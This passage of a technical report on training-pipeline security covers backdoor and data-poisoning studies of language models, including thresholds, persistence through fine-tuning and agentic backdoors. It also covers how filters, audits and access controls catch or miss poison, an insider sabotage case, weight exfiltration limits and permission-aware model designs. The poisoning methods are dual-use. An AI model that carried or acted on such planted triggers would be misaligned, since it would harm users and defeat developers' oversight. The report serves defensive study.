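The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was no harder to poison. The researchers tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, too few to locate the threshold precisely. It could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could move within that range as models grow. But the researchers also tested the models during training, and models of different sizes learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents.

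A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, and again their number mattered far more than their share.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Reaching a success rate above 80 percent took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these results in which the number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but they warn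 that other formulas would fit about as well. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, had a much larger effect. In one test, lowering it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

General damage to a model does depend on the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text:

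Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a clean model) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the clean text while the poison stays the same halves ε, and the damage shrinks. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured something else. A plausible reason for the difference is that the trigger never appears in clean text, so no amount of clean text teaches the model a different response to it.

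### Whether a backdoor lasts through later training

Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor after pre-training but before fine-tuning or preference training. According to them, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a gibberish backdoor survived both later stages, while one that made the model obey harmful requests mostly didn't. Zhang and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on less text than their size called for. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which pre-training poison survived when it made up 0.01% to 0.1% of the data.

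Souly and colleagues' follow-up favours the defender. They took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success to below 30 percent, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. However, that training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted may not get the same results.

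Two other experiments found that later training weakened the poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attack that poisoned 2 percent of the fine-tuning data worked more than 90 percent of the time until clean preference training deactivated it. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At a dose of 0.1 percent, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) favoured the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 points.

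*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) contrasts with these. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and turned each into an agent that types commands on a computer. They used only clean data for the later fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They then gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt containing the trigger and counted the prompts on which it issued the attacker's command at least once.

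| Weights in the model | Trigger that can occur in an ordinary request | Rare string that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger. Larger models kept more of this backdoor, but in Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. So it is unsafe to generalize from either result to every kind of poison.

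In this dataset, 0.1 percent is about 500,000 documents, so the result does not replicate the 250-document one. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. Their documents were short, so 2,500 of them hold about 500,000 tokens, roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. That much poisoned text made Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-weight model output gibberish, but it only rarely produced the harder behaviour that Hu and colleagues tested after full training.

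The figure of 250 is therefore well supported for simple outputs in models that have only been pre-trained. Complex actions in a finished model seem to need far more, although Hu and colleagues' success rates were still rising at the largest size their resources allowed. Both teams tested models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### What a filter can catch

Suppose that an attack needs k poisoned documents in the training set and that a filter catches a fraction r of them. If the attacker plants N documents, N × (1 − r) get through, so the attacker must plant about

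N = k ÷ (1 − r).

For k = 250 and a filter that catches 90 percent, N is 250 ÷ 0.1 = 2,500. A filter that catches 99 percent raises N to 25,000, and one that catches 99.9 percent raises it to 250,000. Somebody who posts automatically may have little trouble posting 2,500 documents, which is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need to catch nearly everything.

A filter that catches more poisoned text usually discards more good text too. For example, if 250 documents in a dataset of a billion are poisoned, a filter that catches 90 percent of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would remove 225 poisoned documents and about 10 million good ones, or about 44,000 good documents for each poisoned one.

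The filters that Graf and colleagues tested passed only 5.5 percent of the poisoned pages on which the extractor had kept the planted comment, so r is 0.945. But they also passed only 7.2 percent of pages with genuine comments. The filters evaluate the page as a whole, and the comment hardly affects the result, so nearly all of their effect comes from discarding pages of that type.

To get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset at a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. That number overstates the difficulty, because most of the failures are pages with no comment section, which an attacker can skip. Counting only pages that have one, the figure falls to 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, provided that the sites accept the comments and the crawler comes back. The number of comments needed could be much higher, though, because Graf and colleagues take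 the threshold of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose documents were many times longer than a comment of about 40 words.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference to how many poisoned pages survived. The tested version compares whole documents, so it keeps both pages when the same comment appears under two different articles. Comparing shorter passages would catch exact copies of a comment, but an attacker can reword each one.

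Anomaly filters look for text that seems out of place, such as strings of random characters or imitation chat transcripts, and should work well against gibberish. But Hu and colleagues found that poison that looked more normal could also be more effective. In their largest model, with the trigger that occurs in ordinary requests, poison written as ordinary prose had a 92.7 percent success rate, compared with 3.2 percent for poison written as imitation conversations.

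Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but that about two thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning. A good rewriter preserves what a page claims, including false claims.

RAND also recommends watching the training loss, a running measure of the model's prediction errors, for anomalies that might reveal poisoned text. It gives no figures for how well this works. Monitoring the loss could plausibly expose a large or clumsy attack, but 250 documents scattered through 260 billion tokens are unlikely to shift the average noticeably.

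### Reading a sample

A curator could skip the filters and read some of the documents. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, each randomly chosen document has a chance of 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 of being one of them. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22.

The audit misses the attack 78 percent of the time, even if the reader recognises every poisoned document. At a minute per document, the audit would take one person about eight years. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned document requires a sample of about 12 million documents.

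An audit has an advantage over a filter in that it discards no good data. If the poisoned documents all share an odd string, finding one also lets the curator search the whole dataset for that string and remove the rest.

### Choosing sources and waiting

A list of approved sources keeps out every page from an unknown site, but it can also exclude most of the available data. Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3, so a list that excluded it would leave only 3 percent. Approved sources can also be poisoned, as the Wikipedia snapshots show.

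A narrower rule would discard much less data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or comparing successive copies of a page and treating new comments as riskier. They didn't test these ideas, but they found comment sections on 3.4 percent of crawled pages, so even dropping every such page, rather than only its comments, would lose no more than that. Removing comments would not stop poison written by a page's owner or placed on an expired domain by its buyer.

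Where somebody is checking the content, a delay before it is used gives them time to remove poisoned text. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent, so a fifth as many would get through. They also suggested saving articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, this would protect about 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5 ÷ 24) from a randomly timed edit. Neither measure discards good articles, and the only drawback is that the text is slightly older. Little-read articles would remain easier targets, as would articles that an attacker changes slowly in ways that look reasonable to a human editor.

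Common Crawl has no editors, so a curator can't wait for them to remove poisoned text. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different sites, but they leave open how that would work in practice. A curator can still keep dated, versioned copies of each dataset. These don't keep poisoned text out, but a team can use them to compare two versions and work out which models trained on the poisoned one.

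### Annotators, synthetic data and user feedback

Fine-tuning and preference data often come from inside the project or from contractors, so they never pass through web filters. The datasets are also small, and the fine-tuning results show that 50 to 90 bad examples can be enough, a number one paid annotator could write. Batzolis and colleagues also mention attackers who are not annotators but get in through the annotation platform.

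Small datasets are much easier to audit. If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, reading 100 at random gives about a 60 percent chance of seeing at least one, and reading 300 gives about 94 percent. This again assumes that the reader can recognize a poisoned example, which is harder when it is a subtly wrong ranking than when it is an answer in the wrong language.

A developer can also give the same item to several annotators who don't know each other and compare their answers. The others then outvote a lone saboteur, but the developer pays for each label several times. Discarding every item the annotators disagree on would also remove good data, because honest people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Using separate suppliers for fine-tuning data and preference data may also help. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference data reversed the effect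 of poisoned fine-tuning data, but a developer can't count on clean preference data if the same contractor provides both.

Synthetic data is text written by another model. If that model has a backdoor or has learned false claims, its output may pass them on. Batzolis and colleagues add that, even without an attacker, models trained repeatedly on model-written text can deteriorate and their biases can grow. A developer who records which model wrote each document can at least remove a model's output if that model later turns out to be compromised.

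User feedback needs the most caution, because anyone with an account can supply it. Quarantining it means storing it apart from the approved data until somebody has checked it. Wikipedia's figures suggest that a delay can help a great deal, but only because volunteers correct the articles in the meantime. Nobody corrects stored ratings, so the developer has to check them, for example by looking for groups of accounts that push the same unusual answer.

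The order of training may matter too. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor faded as clean training continued, and after about 100,000 clean examples it had almost disappeared. This suggests using feedback early and the most carefully checked data last. However, they weren't testing this as a defence, and it would rely on the checked data being clean.

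## Access control over data, weights and training systems

Anyone who can write to a dataset can poison it after it has passed every check. Going by the results of Souly and colleagues, an insider who can edit the fine-tuning data may need to add only 50 to 90 examples, and one who can edit the training code may not need any. Access control limits who can read, change, copy or run each artifact. Unlike a data filter, it does not depend on recognising the poison.

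Access lists apply to individual files, but training combines the contents of many files into one set of weights without those lists. A company can therefore secure its training system well and still produce a model that gives a salesperson information from the personnel files.

### One change, from request to execution

Suppose an engineer wants to lower the learning rate of a training run and restart it from last night's checkpoint. In a careless organisation, she logs in to the computing cluster, edits a settings file and restarts the job, all from an account that can also read every dataset, delete every checkpoint and stop everyone else's work. A more careful organisation splits the change into steps:

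1. The engineer proposes the new settings in the code repository. Under the rule of least privilege, each person, program or AI agent gets only the permissions its task needs, so her account can propose changes but can't start the run or copy the weights.
2. A colleague reads the proposal and approves it. This is two-person approval, because neither of them can make the change alone. The repository stores a digest of the approved version, so any later edit cancels the approval.
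3. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines, checks the digest and starts the job. A separate team runs the scheduler and can't approve training code. This is separation of duties, which keeps any one person from controlling the whole process.
4. The scheduler gives the job a short-lived credential, a digital pass that expires after an hour, say, unless the scheduler renews it. With this pass, the job can read one dataset and one checkpoint and write to one new folder.
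5. At every step, the systems send an entry to a log that neither the engineer nor her colleague can edit.

RAND recommends attaching permissions to roles, such as annotator or training engineer, and isolating the training environment from other systems. Roles make permissions easier to revoke. When someone changes teams, they lose the old role and its permissions, so nobody has to remember each folder they could open.

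To make tampering evident, the log can store with each entry a digest computed from that entry and the digest before it:

dᵢ = H(entryᵢ, dᵢ₋₁),

where H is the function that computes digests. If someone alters entry 40, digest 40 changes, and so does every digest after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so another team should regularly copy the latest digest to a place the intruder can't reach. The log doesn't block a bad change, but it makes one much harder to hide or deny.

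A rough calculation shows how the number of accounts matters alongside the number of approvals. Suppose that each account has a 1 percent chance per year of falling into bad hands, or of having an owner who turns bad, and that these chances are independent. If n accounts can each change the run alone, the chance that at least one of them is bad is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If a change takes two accounts, the chance that at least two are bad is

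1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

| Accounts with permission | Chance of trouble if one account is enough | Chance of trouble if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

In this example, cutting the list from 100 accounts to five helps more than adding a second approval. The last column overstates the risk in one way, since two bad accounts would also have to work together. It understates the risk if reviewers approve whatever a trusted colleague sends them, because one bad account is then enough.

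Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. CloudSEK, a security firm quoted in Business Standard, warns that a software package attackers compromised in 2026 can vanish in minutes, while the credentials it copied may keep working for weeks or months. A stolen credential that lasts one hour has, on average, half an hour left. But developers' accounts often have permission to create new keys, according to Raj Shastrakar of the security group Unit 42, also quoted in Business Standard. A thief with such an account can issue a new key before the stolen one expires, so few people should have that permission.

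An AI agent that writes pipeline code needs the same limits and a few more. It should have its own account, because if it uses a developer's account, the log can't show which of them made a change. It shouldn't have any permissions that the person it works for lacks, or an intern could bypass their own limits by asking the agent. A separate program can hold the agent's keys and attach them to its requests, so that prompt injection can't make the agent reveal them.

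Approval is harder to arrange when an AI agent proposes the changes. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second person, since both copies may have the same flaw or follow the same planted instruction. An agent can also propose more changes in a day than anyone can read carefully. A sensible compromise is to let the agent experiment freely in an isolated environment with copies of harmless data, and to require human approval before anything reaches shared code, real data or the weights.

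### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It said the tampering affected a research project in its commercialization technology team but no official projects. Fortune (2024) reported that posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated.

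The court of first instance ordered Tian Keyu, a former ByteDance intern, to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. It treated the matter as a breach of contract, not a crime, according to Yang's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

That month the former intern, Tian Keyu, gave his account on a podcast. Yang quotes him as saying that he had GPT write a program to make another intern's jobs stop or hang, and that he ran it manually about five times in roughly ten days. He said he was angry because the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs at will and the team's leaders had done nothing about it.

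Former colleagues responded with a long document alleging something much worse. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their account, in which the sabotage began in March 2024 and continued until someone caught Tian in the act on 30 July. They say his personal folder held several attack programs. One reversed the optimizer, the part of the training code that adjusts the weights, so that training would make a model worse. Another occasionally left machines waiting for each other forever, which looks like a hardware fault, and another manipulated timestamps to mislead an audit. Huxiu stresses that this is one side's account and that Tian had not yet responded to it. iFeng checked the backgrounds of people who signed the document and found that at least two had been interns at ByteDance, which supports their identity more than their allegations.

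If Tian's version is right, least privilege alone would have stopped him, because an intern's account should be able to stop only its owner's jobs. If the other intern was also stopping colleagues' jobs, the whole team's permissions were too broad.

If the colleagues are right, ByteDance needed several controls. One of the projects kept precomputed text data on a server that the whole group shared. Letting only the project's members write to that folder would have kept other interns from altering the data, and comparing digests before each run would have exposed any change. Code review would have caught a reversed optimizer only if the machines had blocked unreviewed code, because reviewers never see a file edited directly on the server. A log on a separate system would have preserved the real times of the intern's edits even if he changed the timestamps. Such a log would probably have shortened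 the sabotage but not prevented it.

An engineer at another company in Beijing misused an account that should have expired. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes how his department moved its data to a new cluster in the summer of 2024 and told staff that they could no longer use the old one, but nobody disabled his login. On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster and used the highest administrator permissions to delete another department's files. When staff noticed 17 hours later, 89 terabytes were gone, including training data and models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

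Closing the account on the day of the move or limiting it to his own department's folders would have prevented this. An alarm could at least have limited the loss. The deletion averaged more than 5 terabytes an hour, so at a steady pace, staff who stopped it after an hour would have saved over 90 percent of the data.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

Anyone who copies a finished checkpoint gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and can try to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

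| Security level | Strongest attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hackers in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state-level hackers in their top-priority operations |

Google DeepMind later used these levels in its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend how strongly to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it should stop, so to reach one, a company has to judge whether its controls would stop that attacker, not just install a list of products.

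Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described two relevant controls when it put its ASL-3 security standard into effect in May 2025. Access to the weights requires authorisation from two people, and the network limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. The second control turns the size of a large model into an advantage for the defender. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, and the time needed to copy it out is

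time = size ÷ rate = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000,000 bytes per second = 200,000 seconds,

or about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes per second. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes a hundred times as long. The same formula gives very different results for smaller files.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 MB/s | At 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight model | 2 TB | 2.3 days | 231 days |
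| The same model, quantized to 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 14 hours | 58 days |
| Model with 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |
| 2,000 pages of documents at 1 MB each | 2 GB | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Small add-on to a model | 100 MB | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |

The network limit has to cover all connections together. If each connection is allowed 100 kilobytes per second, a thief using ten of them needs 23 days instead of 231. Someone also has to notice the traffic, because the limit only delays the theft. A network limit doesn't stop a person from carrying out a disk, which is one reason to combine it with two-person approval.

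A deployed model also has to send out its answers. If 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the service sends 2 megabytes per second, 20 times the stricter limit. The developer therefore needs to send answers through a separate channel that can't carry files.

In January 2026, a US jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing documents like those in the table, more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the chips and software used to train large models (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). Prosecutors said he abused his privileged access. Such files are too small for limiting transfer speed to help much, so a company has to restrict who can open them and look for unusual copying by people who have permission.

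### Why permissions disappear in training

Suppose a company has personnel, finance and sales departments, and its file server checks an access list whenever someone opens a document. If the company fine-tunes one model on all three departments' documents, the training adjusts a single set of weights, which the model uses to answer every user. The weights don't record who was allowed to read the document behind a particular answer.

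*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) demonstrates attacks that exploit this to extract confidential data from AI assistants. It argues that only fixed, rule-based checks can reliably prevent such leaks, and that a system should use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. The company could follow that principle by fine-tuning the shared model only on documents that all three departments may read, but it would lose the benefit of the other documents. The table compares four ways to include these restricted documents.

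| Design | What a salesperson could get from the personnel files | How to withdraw a document | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared fine-tune | Anything the model memorised | Train again | No dependable barrier between departments |
| A separate adapter for each department | Nothing, if the system uses only the sales adapter | Retrain that department's adapter | Weaker answers or more training for people with access to several departments |
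| Retrieval that checks permissions at each query | Nothing, if the access lists are correct | Delete it from the search index | The model learns no lasting skills from the documents |
| Training with differential privacy | Little about any one record, but patterns common to many | Train again | A less accurate model |

### One shared model

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) measured how much text can leak from a model trained in the ordinary way. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from a mathematics dataset and had it continue each text ten times. A document counted as extracted if at least one attempt was 90 percent similar to the original. They extracted 1.6 percent of the documents from this model. The rate was 0.1 percent for a model that had never seen the dataset, probably because some openings have only one obvious continuation.

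It's hard to say how much a model would leak from personnel files. Shi and colleagues deliberately tested the smallest of their restricted datasets, which the model had gone through three times, so they expect other datasets to leak less. An attacker may also not know how a document begins, which would make extraction harder. But the test wouldn't count it as a leak if a model revealed somebody's salary in a sentence that looks nothing like the original.

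A company could try to make the model itself enforce permissions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) builds permission checks into the model's reasoning. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) needs no further training and steers the model's internal activity towards answers the user is allowed to see. Both methods leave the restricted knowledge in weights used for every user, so a clever prompt may still extract it. They may reduce accidental leaks, but a company shouldn't rely on them to stop a determined employee.

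### A separate adapter for each department

The company can keep the departments apart by training a small add-on, or adapter, for each one and leaving the original model unchanged. In the common method LoRA, the original weights form a large table W, and the adapter adds the product of two narrow tables:

W′ = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter holds only 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. The system can therefore store many adapters and switch between them for each user.

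Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) used such adapters to enforce permissions in *Permissioned LLMs*. A separate login system determines which departments' data the user may see, and the model answers with the matching adapter. The model does not use an adapter trained on personnel files when it answers a salesperson, so no prompt from the salesperson can extract those files. They also tried telling the model in its prompt what to withhold, and found this ineffective.

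A manager who may see the data of two departments is harder to serve. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three solutions:

- Activate runs both adapters and averages their effects. It needs no extra training, but the adapters interfere with each other.
- Merge combines the two adapters into one beforehand. It copes better than Activate with more than two departments, though quality still falls as their number grows.
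- Union trains a new adapter on the combined data of both departments. It gives the best answers and takes the most computing.

With n departments there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, and each department's data appears in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them. For three departments, Union needs up to seven adapters and trains on each document up to four times. For ten, it needs up to 1,023 adapters and trains on each document up to 512 times. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations, but acknowledge that their methods don't scale well beyond a handful of departments and can't handle complicated hierarchies.

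One of the two measures of separation is the utility gap, which is the change in a model's score on one department's questions when the system switches to an adapter for other departments. The table shows this gap, measured in accuracy, for Llama-3.1-8B when each user can access two departments. Topics or document categories stand in for departments.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
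| WMDP, questions on hazardous subjects | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1, news stories | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The gap can be small even without a leak, because the departments know similar things or because the combined adapter answers so badly that switching to the wrong one makes little difference. The other measure, the domain distinguishability index, avoids this problem. An auditor takes training documents from two departments, activates the adapter for one, and uses a membership-inference attack to guess which documents that adapter learned from. A successful attack normally reveals a privacy problem, but here it is desirable because it shows that the adapters are distinct. A score of 1 means perfect guessing, and 0.5 is no better than chance. With the simplest attack, all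 three solutions scored at least 0.90 on these four datasets.

An average like this can hide a small mistake. If somebody files ten payroll sheets in the sales folder, the sales adapter learns from them and the score hardly changes. Protection therefore depends more on correct access lists and adapter switching than on a high score.

*AC-LoRA* may reduce interference between adapters. It searches only the adapters the user has permission to use, picks those whose documents resemble the question, and combines their responses.

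### Separate experts that owners can withdraw

Shi and colleagues applied a similar idea to much larger datasets, whose owners may not be willing to show them to each other. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which a component called a router chooses a few specialised parts, the experts, to process each token. For an input x, the output of such a layer is

y = p₁M₁(x) + p₂M₂(x) + … + pₖMₖ(x),

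where the M's are the chosen experts and the p's are the router's weights for them. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, which requires access to all the data.

In FlexOlmo, each data owner starts from the same public model and trains separately on private data. The owner adds one expert, copied from part of the public model, and one router row, which represents the kind of text that suits the expert. The owner trains only these two parts and freezes the rest. During training, the new expert learns to work with the unchanged public one. The developers then combine the experts and router rows into one model, so the owners don't have to hand over any documents. If an owner withdraws, the developers delete that owner's expert and router row.

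This separation reduces model quality somewhat. The table gives average scores on 24 tasks for models trained on public text plus mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of combining separately trained models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training with the same computing but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training with all the data and twice the computing | 51.5 |

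FlexOlmo scores 3.7 points lower than a model trained jointly on the same data, but some of that gap may come from the extra computing used in joint training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from a larger version of FlexOlmo, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

The experts still memorise text. With the mathematics expert included, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 percent of the test documents, less than half the rate of the ordinary model but above the 0.1 percent baseline. Removal protects an expert's owner only if the people running the model carry it out, and anyone who already has a copy of all the weights can keep using the expert.

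### Checking permissions at each query

In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the user's question, so the company doesn't have to train the model on the documents. O'Brien and colleagues' models answered well when given a passage on a subject that had been filtered out of their training data, so a model can often use such text without further training.

The search program has to check permissions before any text reaches the model. Jayaraman and colleagues formally define a rule in which the login system maps a user's credentials to a set of departments and the search covers only those departments' documents. If the program retrieves everything and relies on the model to withhold some of it, a clever prompt may bypass this protection, as with the shared fine-tune.

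Access control must be stricter in group conversations because every participant sees the assistant's answers. If a personnel manager and a salesperson share a chat, an answer could show the salesperson a passage that only the manager may read. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* proposes limiting the assistant to documents that every participant may read.

Permission changes take effect fastest with retrieval. Someone removed from an access list loses access at the next question, provided that the search program checks the current list. If it uses a copy made each night, a dismissed employee could keep access until the next update. Stored answers need the same checks as the original documents because they may repeat restricted text. The drawback of retrieval is that the model receives only a few passages at a time and doesn't pick up a department's vocabulary or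 habits as it might through training.

### Training with differential privacy

Separate adapters and retrieval with permission checks control which users can draw on a document. Differential privacy instead limits what anyone at all can learn about a single record, even somebody who has stolen the weights. It works by adding randomness to training. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

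P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For example, S could contain every model that correctly completes the words "Anna's salary is". Suppose that training without Anna's record produces such a model 1 percent of the time, by luck. With ε = 2, including her record can raise this to at most e² × 1 percent, or about 7.4 percent, plus a small extra allowance, δ. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 percent plus δ. A strong guarantee therefore needs both ε and δ to be low.

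Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained *VaultGemma*, a Google model with a billion weights, this way from the start. At each step, their program picked about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens at random and calculated how each one would change the weights. It shrank any change above a fixed size to that size, added the changes together with random noise, and updated the model. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the largest change that one sequence could make. This is enough to obscure a single sequence, but the model can still learn patterns shared by thousands of sequences.

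The resulting model satisfies differential privacy with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. To test for memorised text, Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. They found no exact or close copies, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some. This means the true rate of copying on this test is probably below about three in a million.

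The model is noticeably weaker than its contemporaries. The table compares it with Gemma 3, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The last row, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), gives an average score for the factual accuracy of texts about AI.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
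|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that models produced by private training are about as good as those ordinary training produced five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably exaggerates how much private training reduces quality, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

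The guarantee also covers only one sequence at a time, and VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the standard calculation multiplies ε by seven, giving ε = 14 and a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. At that level the guarantee is almost meaningless, although the real leak may be much smaller. A long document that spans several sequences weakens the guarantee in the same way. In the three-department company, a payroll sheet that reappears every month would be poorly protected unless the company treats all its versions as one record.

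Differential privacy also doesn't hide what many records have in common. If 500 personnel files mention a secret plan to close an office, the model can learn the plan without depending on any one file. Differential privacy can't give a salesperson and a personnel manager different access either, since both use the same model. Jayaraman and colleagues reject it as a form of access control because they want a rule that a user either passes or fails, and differential privacy only limits probabilities.

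Private training protects only the data used in that stage. Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not protect text that a model memorised during ordinary pre-training. Likewise, VaultGemma's private pre-training does not protect payroll data if the company later fine-tunes the model on it in the ordinary way.

For the company with three departments, retrieval is the safest choice for facts such as salaries and contracts, because the access lists still apply. Adapters make more sense for skills and vocabulary that a department wants the model to learn. However, an adapter is small enough to be stolen over the network in minutes, even under a strict traffic limit, and the thief can then use it without logging in. This is a good reason to train an adapter with differential privacy if it draws on personal records, as Shi and colleagues recommend for experts trained on sensitive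 data.

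## Integrity of the code and tools that train the model

Access control limits which jobs can reach the data and the weights, but people outside the company wrote most of the code in a job, and each package the job loads gets the job's permissions. If the scheduler lets a run read one dataset and write to one folder, a malicious package inside the run can do both.

### What a training job trusts

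| Component | What it does | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Carries out the calculations and adjusts the weights | Change the weights without poisoning any data |
| Packages | Read files, split text into tokens, contact other services | Run any code with the job's permissions and copy its credentials |
| Container image | Bundles an operating system with the software a job needs | Put altered software on every machine at once |
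| Build server | Turns source code into packages and images, tests them and publishes them | Publish something different from the code that colleagues reviewed |
| Scheduler | Assigns jobs to machines | Swap a job's code or data |
| Experiment tracker | Records the settings and results of each run | Falsify the record of which model passed |
| Evaluation scripts | Test the model | Give a bad model good scores |

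Batzolis and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how one break-in can spread to other systems. An attacker takes over the build server and uses it to insert a poisoned model into the deployment process. From there, the attacker alters the experiment records so that the model seems to have passed its tests, turns off the filters that would catch its strange outputs, and silences the alerts that would warn the defenders.

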